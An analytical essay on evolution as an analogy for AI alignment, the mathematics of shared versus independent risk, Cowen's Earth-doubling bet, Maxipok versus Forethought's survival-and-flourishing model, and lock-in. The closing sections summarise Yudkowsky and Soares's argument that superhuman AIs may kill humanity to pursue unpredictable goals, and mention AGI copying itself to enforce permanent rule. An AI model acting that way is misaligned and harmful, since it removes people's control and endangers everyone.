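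Yudkowsky distinguishes what caused the taste for sugar from what it does now. The taste evolved because, over thousands of generations, people who had it had more surviving children, but today it may leave people with fewer. Neither fact settles whether chocolate is worth eating, which he leaves to each person's moral philosophy. He likes the taste and would be happy with a less harmful chocolate, or with a body that coped with it better.

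Heylighen calls tastes like this "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that tastes something bitter spits the berry out before any poison can kill it, so the taste replaces selection by death. More complex animals can avoid harm even earlier. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the pain will walk around the bush. Heylighen stresses that organisms have many such selectors, each for a different part of the problem, and never combine them into a single utility score.

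These proxies sometimes fail, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Heylighen answers that natural selection eliminates organisms that make such mistakes systematically. But that takes many generations, and people can change their surroundings within one.

Contraception is a clear example of the difference. For most of human history, people who wanted sex usually had children, whether or not they wanted them, so the desire for sex was a good proxy for fitness. Effective contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children. A woman who uses it is knowingly pursuing her own goals. She may want sex, a career and two children rather than six, and contraception helps her get all of them while probably lowering her fitness.

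AI safety researchers often describe human evolution as a failure, because it optimised humans for genetic fitness and they ended up wanting other things. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that "optimised for genetic fitness" is loose shorthand. That seems right, since nobody set a target for humans or for the moths. But the objection doesn't narrow the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes.

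In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses a thought experiment to test how far people's desires differ from maximising inclusive genetic fitness. This measure counts the copies of her genes that a person passes on herself and those she helps her relatives pass on. Soares imagines that someone offers to kill you and turn your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. If inclusive fitness were all you wanted, this would be one of the best offers you could get, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares grants that people care a great deal about having children, but he doubts that they care about their children's genomes. He expects parents would go on loving children who somehow moved from flesh to silicon.

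### Are humans an evolutionary success?

Soares and Yudkowsky have used this history as a warning about AI. If natural selection produced minds that want something other than fitness, training an AI on human values might produce a mind that wants something other than those values. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the example supports the opposite conclusion. There are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He says humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape, measured by copies of genes. Many people use condoms and many never reproduce, but he thinks this is irrelevant when the total is so high. He adds that some people, such as the old noble families who talked of bloodlines, do seem to pursue something close to fitness.

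Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we would expect to find the remains of earlier civilisations, built by clever dinosaurs or elephants that then died out. The absence of such remains is weak evidence against this tendency, because the more likely explanation is that no earlier species became intelligent enough to build anything.

A commenter on Cannell's essay objects to counting copies at all, because natural selection raises the frequency of some genes relative to their rivals and can do so while the total falls. The commenter describes a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole species as it spreads. Suppose carriers always leave 5% more descendants than non-carriers. While the gene is rare, non-carriers leave 1.02 descendants each. When nearly everyone has it, non-carriers leave only 0.92 and carriers about 0.97. The gene takes over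 because of its carriers' constant advantage, and the species then shrinks by about 3% a generation until it is extinct. A gene that slightly harms its carriers but helps everyone else disappears.

Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups. A local population in which a harmful gene spreads may die out, and neighbours without the gene can replace it. His critic answers that most selection happens among genes within a species, and even a commenter who partly defends Cannell agrees. If so, competition between groups will save some species from genes like this, but not necessarily all.

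The disagreement over whether humans are an evolutionary success is largely about what to count. If we count genes by their share of the gene pool, the question has no answer, because the rival versions of a gene always add up to 100%. One version can gain only if another loses, so the species as a whole neither gains nor loses. If we instead ask whether each individual passes on as many copies of their genes as they could, most people fall far short. For example, a man who wanted only to maximise his fitness would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him.

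Humans look very successful only when we judge success by species, and even then the answer depends on the measure. Humans outnumber chimpanzees, but insects vastly outnumber humans. Another commenter proposes total body mass, which puts cattle ahead of us because we breed them for food, though few people would want to live as cattle do.

Cannell is therefore right that humans are numerous, and Soares is right that they don't aim at fitness. Intentions are more useful than population size for predicting what minds do when they gain new options, because today's population mostly reflects a time when people who wanted sex usually had children. Reliable contraception is recent, and many rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations. Groups that have more children may eventually outnumber the rest, as one of Cannell's commenters predicts, unless their descendants adopt their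 neighbours' habits first.

### Growth when everyone shares the risk

A species can multiply for thousands of years and then die out in a single year, so its success depends on the risks it runs as well as on its average growth. Suppose one type of animal nests on high ground and multiplies its numbers by 1.1 every year. Another nests on flood plains. Its numbers triple in dry years and are multiplied by 0.3 in flood years, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Its average growth factor is (3 + 0.3) / 2 = 1.65, which is higher than the first type's 1.1.

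Now suppose that each flood hits every nest on the plain. A population of 1,000 grows to 3,000 in a dry year, then drops to 900 in a flood year. If the flood comes first, the population drops to 300, then grows to 900. Either way, the type loses a tenth of its members over the two years. A steady yearly growth factor of √(3 × 0.3), or about 0.95, would give the same result. Unlike 1.65, which is the arithmetic mean, this is the geometric mean, the right average for quantities that multiply from year to year.

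If each nest is instead beside a different river, and the rivers flood independently, about half the animals do well in any year and half do badly. A population of 1,000 becomes roughly 500 × 3 + 500 × 0.3 = 1,650. Each animal faces the same odds as before, but good and bad luck now balance out within each year, so the population actually grows by a factor of about 1.65.

| Starting with 1,000 animals | Growth factor in a typical year | Number after 20 typical years |
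|---|---|---|
| High ground | 1.1 | 6,700 |
| Flood plains, separate floods | 1.65 | 22 million |
| Flood plains, shared floods | 0.95 | 350 |

Even with shared floods, the expected number of animals on the plains after 20 years is 22 million. A few extremely lucky histories account for almost all of that figure. In the one history in a million with no floods, there would be 3.5 trillion animals, assuming they had enough food. The type on the plains has only about a 25% chance of outnumbering the type on high ground after 20 years and about a 10% chance after 100, and that chance approaches zero as time passes.

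Logarithms make it easier to compare types that face shared risks. They turn multiplication into addition, so the type with the highest expected logarithm of its growth factor outgrows the others in the long run. For the flood plains, the expected logarithm is ½ log 3 + ½ log 0.3, or about −0.05 using natural logarithms, and a negative value means decline. For the high ground, it is log 1.1, or about 0.10.

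A type does better still if half its members nest on the plains and half on high ground each year. Its numbers then multiply by 2.05 in a dry year and 0.7 in a flood year, for a geometric mean of about 1.2. A population can therefore benefit when some of its members take a gamble that would ruin it if they all did. Biologists call spreading risk in this way bet-hedging.

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) gives harsh winters as an example of shared risk and predators as an example of risk that may be independent. Most real risks are somewhere in between. Okasha reports an approximate rule from the biologist John Gillespie, which takes the expected number of offspring and subtracts half the variance if the risk is entirely shared, or the variance divided by the population size if it is independent. The correction for independent risk is tiny in a large population, but a small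 population can die out because its members happen to have bad luck at the same time.

### Would evolution produce expected-utility maximisers?

Suppose people inherit their attitudes to gambles about how many children they will have, and selection favours the attitudes that lead to the fastest population growth. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asks whether the resulting people would maximise expected utility. They would if the environment never changed, so that the only risks were independent ones. The type that maximises its expected number of offspring would then take over, and its utility would be the number of offspring. Okasha adds that if all risk is shared, the winning type also maximises expected utility, but its utility is the logarithm of the number of offspring.

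When people face a mixture of shared and independent risk, evolutionary success does not correspond to maximising the expected value of any utility function of their own number of offspring. Okasha explains this with an example of Robson's. In lottery A, one coin toss decides for the whole population whether everybody has nine offspring or everybody has one. In lottery B, each person tosses her own coin and has either 8.5 offspring or one. A has the higher expected utility under every utility function that ranks more offspring above fewer, because it gives the same odds and a better prize. But A has a geometric mean of 3, while a large population playing B grows by a factor of 4.75, so people who choose B take over.

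Okasha explains that two other theorists, Alan Grafen and Philip Curry, keep expected utility by letting a person's utility depend on how many offspring she has relative to the population average. Nine offspring are then worth less in a year when everyone has nine. As with the traveller who doesn't want to be a coward, the preferences become consistent once we describe the outcomes more fully. Okasha doubts that evolution could often produce such a utility function, since an animal would have to keep track of everyone else's offspring. He thinks it quite plausible that evolution tends to produce creatures that violate expected utility theory.

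Some experimental evidence supports this. Rats violate the independence axiom in broadly the same way as people, which suggests a common evolutionary origin. But Okasha leaves open whether shared risk explains the particular violations that psychologists have found. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that people are right to break the axiom, because a habit that spread by helping our ancestors to multiply can still leave us open to a money pump.

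Later models show that the effect of shared risk depends on its kind. Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), distinguish environmental changes that alter birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly reduce the population. In their model, expected utility can describe the best attitude to changing birth and death rates, which treats shared and independent risks alike. But it can't describe the best attitude to disasters, which is less tolerant of shared risk than of independent risk. Robson and Samuelson, in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019), even find conditions under which shared risk in the fertility of the young speeds up population growth.

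Extinction is the most extreme shared disaster. Suppose a type grows tenfold in 99 years out of 100 on average, and in the remaining year a plague kills every member. The arithmetic mean of its yearly growth factor is 9.9, but the geometric mean is zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero however large the earlier growth was.

Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggests that Robson's result may explain why people worry more about war, plague and ecological collapse than about car accidents and heart attacks. He may be right, but there are other explanations. For example, people feel more in control of a car than of a plague.

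### Double or nothing with the Earth

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian". Cowen proposed a game, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

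Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the two Earths couldn't interact, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and a ready-made copy would less than double the total value. Apart from that, he was willing to consider the pure hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead him into nonexistence, as in the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a game with an infinite expected prize. *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox* quotes Bankman-Fried's reply that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

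| Rounds | Earths if every toss succeeds | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

Someone whose utility is proportional to the number of Earths accepts every round. If she has W Earths, playing gives her 0.51 × 2W + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02W in expectation, which is more than W however large W is. But if she makes the best choice in each round, she never stops, so she is certain to lose everything eventually. She has no best plan either, because any plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds has a lower expected value than a plan to play one more.

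If her utility is logarithmic, as Bernoulli proposed to resolve the St Petersburg paradox, she refuses to play at all. The logarithm falls without limit as the number of Earths approaches zero, so losing everything is infinitely bad and no prize can make up for even a small chance of it. Like anyone who refuses every risk of extinction, she violates the continuity axiom.

A milder version avoids this problem by making her utility the logarithm of one plus the number of Earths, so that extinction counts as zero. One Earth is then worth about 0.69 and two are worth about 1.10. Playing has an expected utility of 0.51 × 1.10 = 0.56, so she still refuses. She would need a 63% chance of success to risk one Earth for two, and a 91% chance to risk 1,024 for 2,048. She differs from someone with linear utility only in how much she values another Earth when some already exist. A ceiling on utility would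 also make her stop at some point.

Someone who cares only about whether humanity persists has even less reason to play, since the first toss cuts its chance of survival from 100% to 51%. She might play if the Earth were already in great danger, because a second Earth would be a backup. Suppose each Earth independently has the same chance of being lost to some other disaster. Playing one round then improves the odds that at least one Earth survives only if that chance is above about 96%.

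The bet would be much better if every Earth tossed its own coin. Starting from one Earth, there would still be about a 96% chance of eventually losing them all, but starting from 100 Earths the chance would be under 2%, and the number of Earths would usually grow by about 2% a round. In Cowen's game, having more Earths gives no protection, because one toss decides the fate of them all. After ten wins in a row, there would still be a 49% chance of losing all 1,024 Earths on the next toss.

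## Should futures be ranked by whether humanity survives or by how good they are?

In Cowen's game, every Earth is worth as much as every other. In real decisions about existential risk, measures that make survival more likely may also change how good life is for the survivors. If a government puts cameras in every laboratory to stop terrorists from building a biological weapon, people may be safer but less free, perhaps for a very long time. Someone who ranks futures only by whether humanity survives has no reason to object to that loss of freedom, but someone who ranks them by how good they are has to weigh it against the added safety.

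### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom offers Maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. It saves them a lot of work because they only have to minimize the chance of existential catastrophe, without deciding how good each acceptable future would be. It led to the same choice between policies X and Y as expected utility did.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a case where the two rankings differ. In it, small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that could kill everyone. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten its control over citizens, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

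Suppose the future without a world government is worth 1 if humanity survives, and extinction is worth 0. Staying as we are has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and forming the government has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. A loss of 5% isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, so someone who follows Maxipok forms the government, even though that has the lower expected value.

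MacAskill and Assadi use a formula to separate the two effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money she controls, and x stands for the act she is considering. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the act changes expected value by

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

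They call the first part the act's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04. The government would be worth forming if it made the future less than 1% worse, or if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

The example includes only one century of danger. If the weapons remain and every later century brings another 1% risk, humanity's chance of lasting six centuries without a world government is about 94%. A government that removed the risk for good would then be the better choice, unless a milder measure, such as better vaccines, could remove the risk in the meantime.

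A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, defends Bostrom's rule differently. The commenter suggests that most permanent changes with predictable effects on the far future would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise be. Such changes already count as existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would try to prevent them.

The reason policy Y is better than policy X depends on this classification. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, switching from X to Y has an existential impact of −0.9 and a trajectory impact of 40.5, so Y is better entirely because of the quality of the future. If the despotism also counts as a catastrophe, Y is better because it makes catastrophe less likely. The commenter's reply therefore works for large losses of value but not for a loss of 5%, and the commenter accepts that "most" leaves room for exceptions.

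### Do likely futures fall into two groups?

Small losses would matter little if they were very rare. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call the strong form of this assumption Dichotomy. It holds if nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one close to zero value and one at some high value, and if nobody can move the future outside them. People could then do a lot of good by making the high cluster more likely, but very little by improving a future within its cluster.

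One reason to expect two clusters is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits it, while one farther away escapes. Similarly, a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value might almost always go on to reach 90%.

They doubt this because power might end up with a single immortal dictator, who could learn what is morally valuable and not care. If he suspected that good arguments would change his mind, he could avoid hearing them.

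A more careful version of the argument relies on wealth. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more. Suppose a woman's utility is the natural logarithm of the dollars she spends on herself, plus 0.001 for every dollar she spends on doing good. She spends her first $1,000 on herself, because until then another dollar for herself adds more than 0.001, and she spends the rest on doing good. With $2,000 she gives away half, and with $1 million she gives away 99.9%. If future people are extremely rich, they might use almost everything they have to do good, even if their wish to do so is weak.

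But some selfish desires don't run out either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend their fortunes on what they think is good may also be wrong about what is good. For example, they may fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

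None of this makes a very good future unlikely. A forum version of *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in MacAskill's series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. People may likewise reach a narrow moral target if enough of them aim at it. The examples of the dictator and the temple-builders show that survival doesn't guarantee that they will.

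### Is an ordinary utopia already close to the best?

Dichotomy could also be true because a near-best future is easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. These people have ended war, restored the natural world, and minimized the suffering of animals and artificial minds. Science still advances, without endangering anyone.

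A common-sense utopia seems to have at least a large share of the value of any possible future. MacAskill and Assadi's common-sense intuition is that no future is good enough to justify giving up that utopia for a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This intuition fits the view that value has an upper limit, so adding happiness to a world makes less and less difference as its value approaches that limit. Philosophers also use such a limit to avoid pursuing tiny probabilities of enormous value.

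Refusing the gamble only implies valuing common-sense utopia at more than 0.1% of the best future. Someone who values it at 90% would also have to prefer it to a gamble with an 89% chance of the best future and an 11% chance of extinction. Many people might refuse that gamble too, but doing so implies a much stronger claim about the utopia's value.

The ceiling must also be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't already close to it, since survival would then add little value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most plausible moral views, with or without a ceiling, are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures is near the best under those views.

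Another problem is that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes the value of our actions depend on people we can't affect. If alien civilisations or past societies already contain a great deal of happiness, we start much nearer the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that this should matter to what we do today. They add that when this background happiness is very large, any change we can make covers only a small piece of the curve relating happiness to value, and a small piece of a curve is almost straight. Someone who believes in a ceiling would then value a civilisation nearly ten times as much if it were ten times as large.

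This last step depends on the shape of the curve. If a universe with total happiness T has value T / (T + 1), a civilisation with 9 units of happiness reaches 90% of the ceiling by itself, and one with 90 units reaches 99%. If there are also a million units of alien happiness, the larger civilisation adds about ten times as much value as the smaller one, as MacAskill and Assadi say. But they give the hyperbolic tangent as an example of a curve with a ceiling, and on that curve a large amount of alien happiness shrinks both contributions by about the same proportion, so the smaller civilisation still adds almost as much value as the larger one would. Someone who believes in a ceiling can therefore avoid this objection by choosing a curve like the hyperbolic tangent, but still has to explain why aliens affect how much is at stake.

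### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining ground for Dichotomy is that one use of resources may be far better than the other likely ones. This argument doesn't need a ceiling on value or any moral convergence. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer designed to feel the most pleasure per joule. If other likely uses of resources are on average less than a thousandth as good, a civilisation that makes valorium has an enormously valuable future, and one that makes anything else has almost nothing by comparison.

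They warn against arguing for this view from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, because future people won't arrange matter at random. Almost every possible arrangement of car parts also fails to be a car, but General Motors makes cars because it doesn't assemble the parts at random.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too.

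MacAskill and Assadi also propose a test in which you choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Someone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,250 times better than her own best should choose the three days, but few people seem inclined to.

Human preferences may be a poor guide, though, because natural selection doesn't select for happiness. A predator can end an animal's chance of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can help its fitness as much that quickly. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that this is why terrible pain is easier to cause than intense joy, and that other kinds of minds might feel joy as intense as our worst pain. They are undecided about whether the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest.

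Different groups may control different parts of the universe. Suppose groups that make valorium hold 30% of the reachable star systems and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 30% of the maximum, which is in neither cluster. Raising their share to 31% would add another percentage point of value without preventing any catastrophe. A similar split can happen when one person spends part of her budget on valorium and the rest on herself. This seems the best argument against Dichotomy, because it doesn't require us to settle what is valuable or how people will behave.

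MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who is unsure about Dichotomy shouldn't act as though there were only two clusters of futures. If she gives equal probability to Dichotomy and to the view that futures are spread evenly from worthless to best, about 40% of her probability falls on futures worth between 10% and 90% of the maximum.

This argument is weak because the stakes may be higher if Dichotomy is true. If the best futures are a thousand times better on that assumption, it could dominate her calculation even at low probability. MacAskill and Assadi reply that she would then also have to consider a view on which they are 100,000 times better, and another on which they are ten billion times better, so the most extreme view would always dominate. That is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but it also means nobody has a reliable way to average value across moral theories,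 and the simple argument from uncertainty depends on one too.

### The survival and flourishing model

If quality varies by degrees, people deciding what to work on need to know how much it could improve. MacAskill offers a simple model in Forethought's *Better Futures* essays of August 2025. In this model, S is the probability that humanity avoids a near-worthless future this century, and F is the average value of the future if it does, as a percentage of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

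Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, and a near-worthless future as one within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The model leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries, on the assumption that nothing we do now will change that chance.

MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise it to 1 × 0.1, or 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the survivors' future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1, or 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Improving F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

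The ratio of the two gains is the odds of survival multiplied by (1 − F) / F. Here the odds are 4 to 1 and (1 − F) / F is 9, so the ratio is 36. The table adds the most cautious and most extreme pairs of numbers that Forethought considers reasonable, and a fourth row for someone who thinks an ordinary utopia is both likely and close to the best possible future.

| | S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from a perfect future for survivors | Ratio |
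|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| Forethought, most cautious | 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| Forethought, most extreme | 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| Ordinary utopia likely and near the top | 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

Quality offers the larger gain whenever F is lower than S, so the conclusion depends on believing that a surviving humanity will probably achieve only a small part of what it could. That belief is hard to test, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill once put F below 1% but has since revised his view. With S at 80%, an F of 1% gives a ratio of 396.

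F also depends on how good the best feasible future is. If we discovered that the best feasible future was ten times better than we had thought, F would fall from 10% to 1% and the ratio would rise from 36 to 396, although nobody's life would be any worse. A wonderful world can therefore have a low F. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best would be barren. Even our own world with all harm and pain removed might be such a future.

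### Is survival easier to influence?

In practice, we can only choose between partial improvements in safety and in the quality of the future. Suppose a budget could remove a tenth of the existential risk in MacAskill's illustration. To do as much good by improving quality, the same budget would have to raise F from 10% to 10.25%. Even this small increase would mean permanently improving everything that happens after we survive.

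MacAskill thinks the best objection to his argument is that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be too hard, and Forethought gives several reasons why it might be. A single company or country can reduce extinction risk by stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic or funding AI safety research, but fair rules for dividing up space or for the rights of artificial minds usually need regulation, often across many countries. Work done now on such distant questions may also turn out to be irrelevant, or come too late if AI advances quickly.

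People also want to survive. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American is worth over $1 trillion to them. Almost nobody would pay to have distant galaxies put to better use. Forethought takes this difference as evidence that work on making the future better is neglected, which would make each extra person working on it more useful, but admits that it may also show how hard the work is.

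Forethought roughly estimates that the problem of poor-quality futures is about 100 times larger than the problem of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the differences in neglect and difficulty cancel out, work on quality should do about 100 times more good than work on survival. Forethought claims only that the two deserve at least roughly equal priority, which is sensibly cautious because all three numbers are guesses. Its most persuasive reason for optimism is that a decade ago hardly anyone could find useful work to do on the risk of an AI takeover, and now dozens of organisations work on it.

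A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, objects that we don't know how to reduce existential risk either. Slowing AI down might make us safer, or it might let someone less careful build it first. This uncertainty weakens the claim that survival is the easier goal, but it doesn't make the future's quality any easier to improve.

Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the average F suggests, because the worlds that need saving may be worse than average. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% chance of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% chance. The average F is 10%. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because that is where most catastrophes happen. The expected value of the future we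 saved is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the average. The numbers are invented, but a correction in this direction is plausible for dangers that come from bad government. It is much less plausible for an asteroid, which is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one.

### Can the survivors correct their mistakes?

Probably the most natural reason to put survival first is that extinction is permanent, while a society that survives can still abolish a bad law or overthrow a tyrant. If later generations fix most of what we get wrong, our efforts to make the future better will make little difference after a few centuries, but our efforts to survive will matter for as long as humanity lasts.

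MacAskill and Assadi use "persistence skepticism" for the view that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. They point out that even if this view were true, it would support maximising the chance that civilisation survives in some form, possibly without humans, rather than Maxipok. Permanent despotism would no longer be a separate danger, because on this view no despotism lasts forever.

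They also think the view is false. They use "lock-in" to mean a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they think it is at least as likely as extinction this century. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It could store copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. Space settlement might have a similar effect. If settlers can defend a star system against much stronger attackers, the first to arrive may keep it for good.

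Even short-lived power could then have permanent effects. A dictator who secures ten years in office might use them to secure twenty more, and develop AGI in that time. Every past empire that tried to last forever failed, but none of them had AGI, so their failure is weak evidence that the next regime will fall, though it is the only direct evidence we have.

For a particular choice, it may be enough to know roughly how likely an effect is to last. In the world-government case, suppose the 5% loss might be permanent, but that otherwise people would soon recover from it. Forming the government is better if the chance of permanence is below 20%, because the expected loss is then less than the 1% gained in survival. Whether to support it therefore depends on whether one expects later generations to reform the government or AI to help it stay in power.

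People can also survive but lose the ability to correct their mistakes. MacAskill wants humanity to aim for "viatopia", his term for a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people still have many futures open to them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest steps such as temporarily banning the settlement of space and requiring governments to renew major treaties. If survival should come first because it leaves people free to change course, protecting that freedom deserves much the same priority.

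### Futures worse than extinction

Some people think permanent despotism would be worse than extinction. If despotism has a utility of −20 instead of 10, policy X has an expected utility of 0.99 × (−20) = −19.8, which is worse than certain extinction. Policy Y has an expected utility of 0.45 × (−20) + 0.45 × 100 = 36. Someone who ranks policies by the chance of survival still prefers X to both Y and certain extinction.

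Maxipok doesn't fully solve this problem. Extinction and a future full of torture are both existential catastrophes, so someone who follows the rule literally is indifferent between a 10% chance of one and a 10% chance of the other. The survival and flourishing model has a related limit, because Forethought assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, making survival more likely would lower the expected value of the future.

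Bad futures are a particular problem for the view that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine "common-sense infernotopia", in which someone has used all the solar system's resources to support vast numbers of beings who live very long lives in agony. Suppose this is about to happen, and a new technology would either painlessly end civilisation first or make the hell ten times larger. They find it at least fairly plausible that we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. If so, a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, and there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

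Someone who thinks value has a ceiling but no floor may have reason to hope for human extinction. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia in one of them is already close to the ceiling, a universe devoted entirely to suffering is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Human survival then has negative expected value unless the chance of that universe is below about one in 10²². She can avoid this conclusion by accepting a floor as well, but then she has to say that beyond some point it hardly matters whether a hell contains ten times as many victims. Someone who is averse to risk, and so gives extra weight to the worst cases, may reach a similar conclusion about extinction without any ceiling.

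Someone can think suffering counts for more than happiness without going that far. In draft work, MacAskill estimated that, given our uncertainty about morality, we should weigh bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as heavily as good things such as happiness. Suppose a surviving humanity will either flourish or create a future with as much suffering as the flourishing one has happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, survival is better than extinction as long as the chance of the miserable future is below 50%. That limit falls to 20% if suffering counts four times as much, and to about 9% if it counts ten times as much.

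MacAskill expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He also notes that many who work on preventing astronomical suffering have come to doubt whether they know how to. He therefore suspects that improving good futures is usually the better use of effort, though he is far from certain. Someone who puts the chance of a miserable future at 15% should still want humanity to survive if she gives suffering four times the weight of happiness, but if she gives it ten times the weight, she should want people to reduce that chance before making survival more likely.

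## Would it count as success if AI replaced humanity?

Anyone who wants humanity to survive has to decide what counts as humanity. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI that wiped out *Homo sapiens* and then built a flourishing civilisation of its own might not have caused an existential catastrophe. Successionists think it could be good for AI to replace us. Whether they are right depends on whether we want our descendants to persist in any form, future beings of any kind to live well, or human beings to exist.

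### Adaptive descendants

From an evolutionary point of view, our heirs are whatever descends from us and lasts. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, reports on his interview with the economist Robin Hanson for a podcast series about which minds deserve to steer the future after us. Hanson warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made its civilisations robust. Unless humanity changes course radically, he expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive successor to replace it. That successor need not be a machine and might equally be a religious community with large families.

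Hanson also doubts that AI descendants would be worthless if human descendants would have value. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI. They argue, as in their warning from human evolution, that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in new circumstances, so we can't predict what AIs will want once they are far more powerful than we are. They also argue that killing us would help AIs get most of the things they could want, and that the AIs that replace us probably won't be happy, because happy minds are rare among possible minds.

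Hanson objects that this argument isn't specific to AI, because natural selection and culture will change our own descendants too. Suppose we divide those descendants into a small group who resemble us and a much larger group who don't. By the same reasoning, we can't predict what the larger group will want, so we should expect them to kill the smaller group and get no joy from it. Few people believe this about their great-grandchildren, so Hanson concludes that the argument proves far too much.

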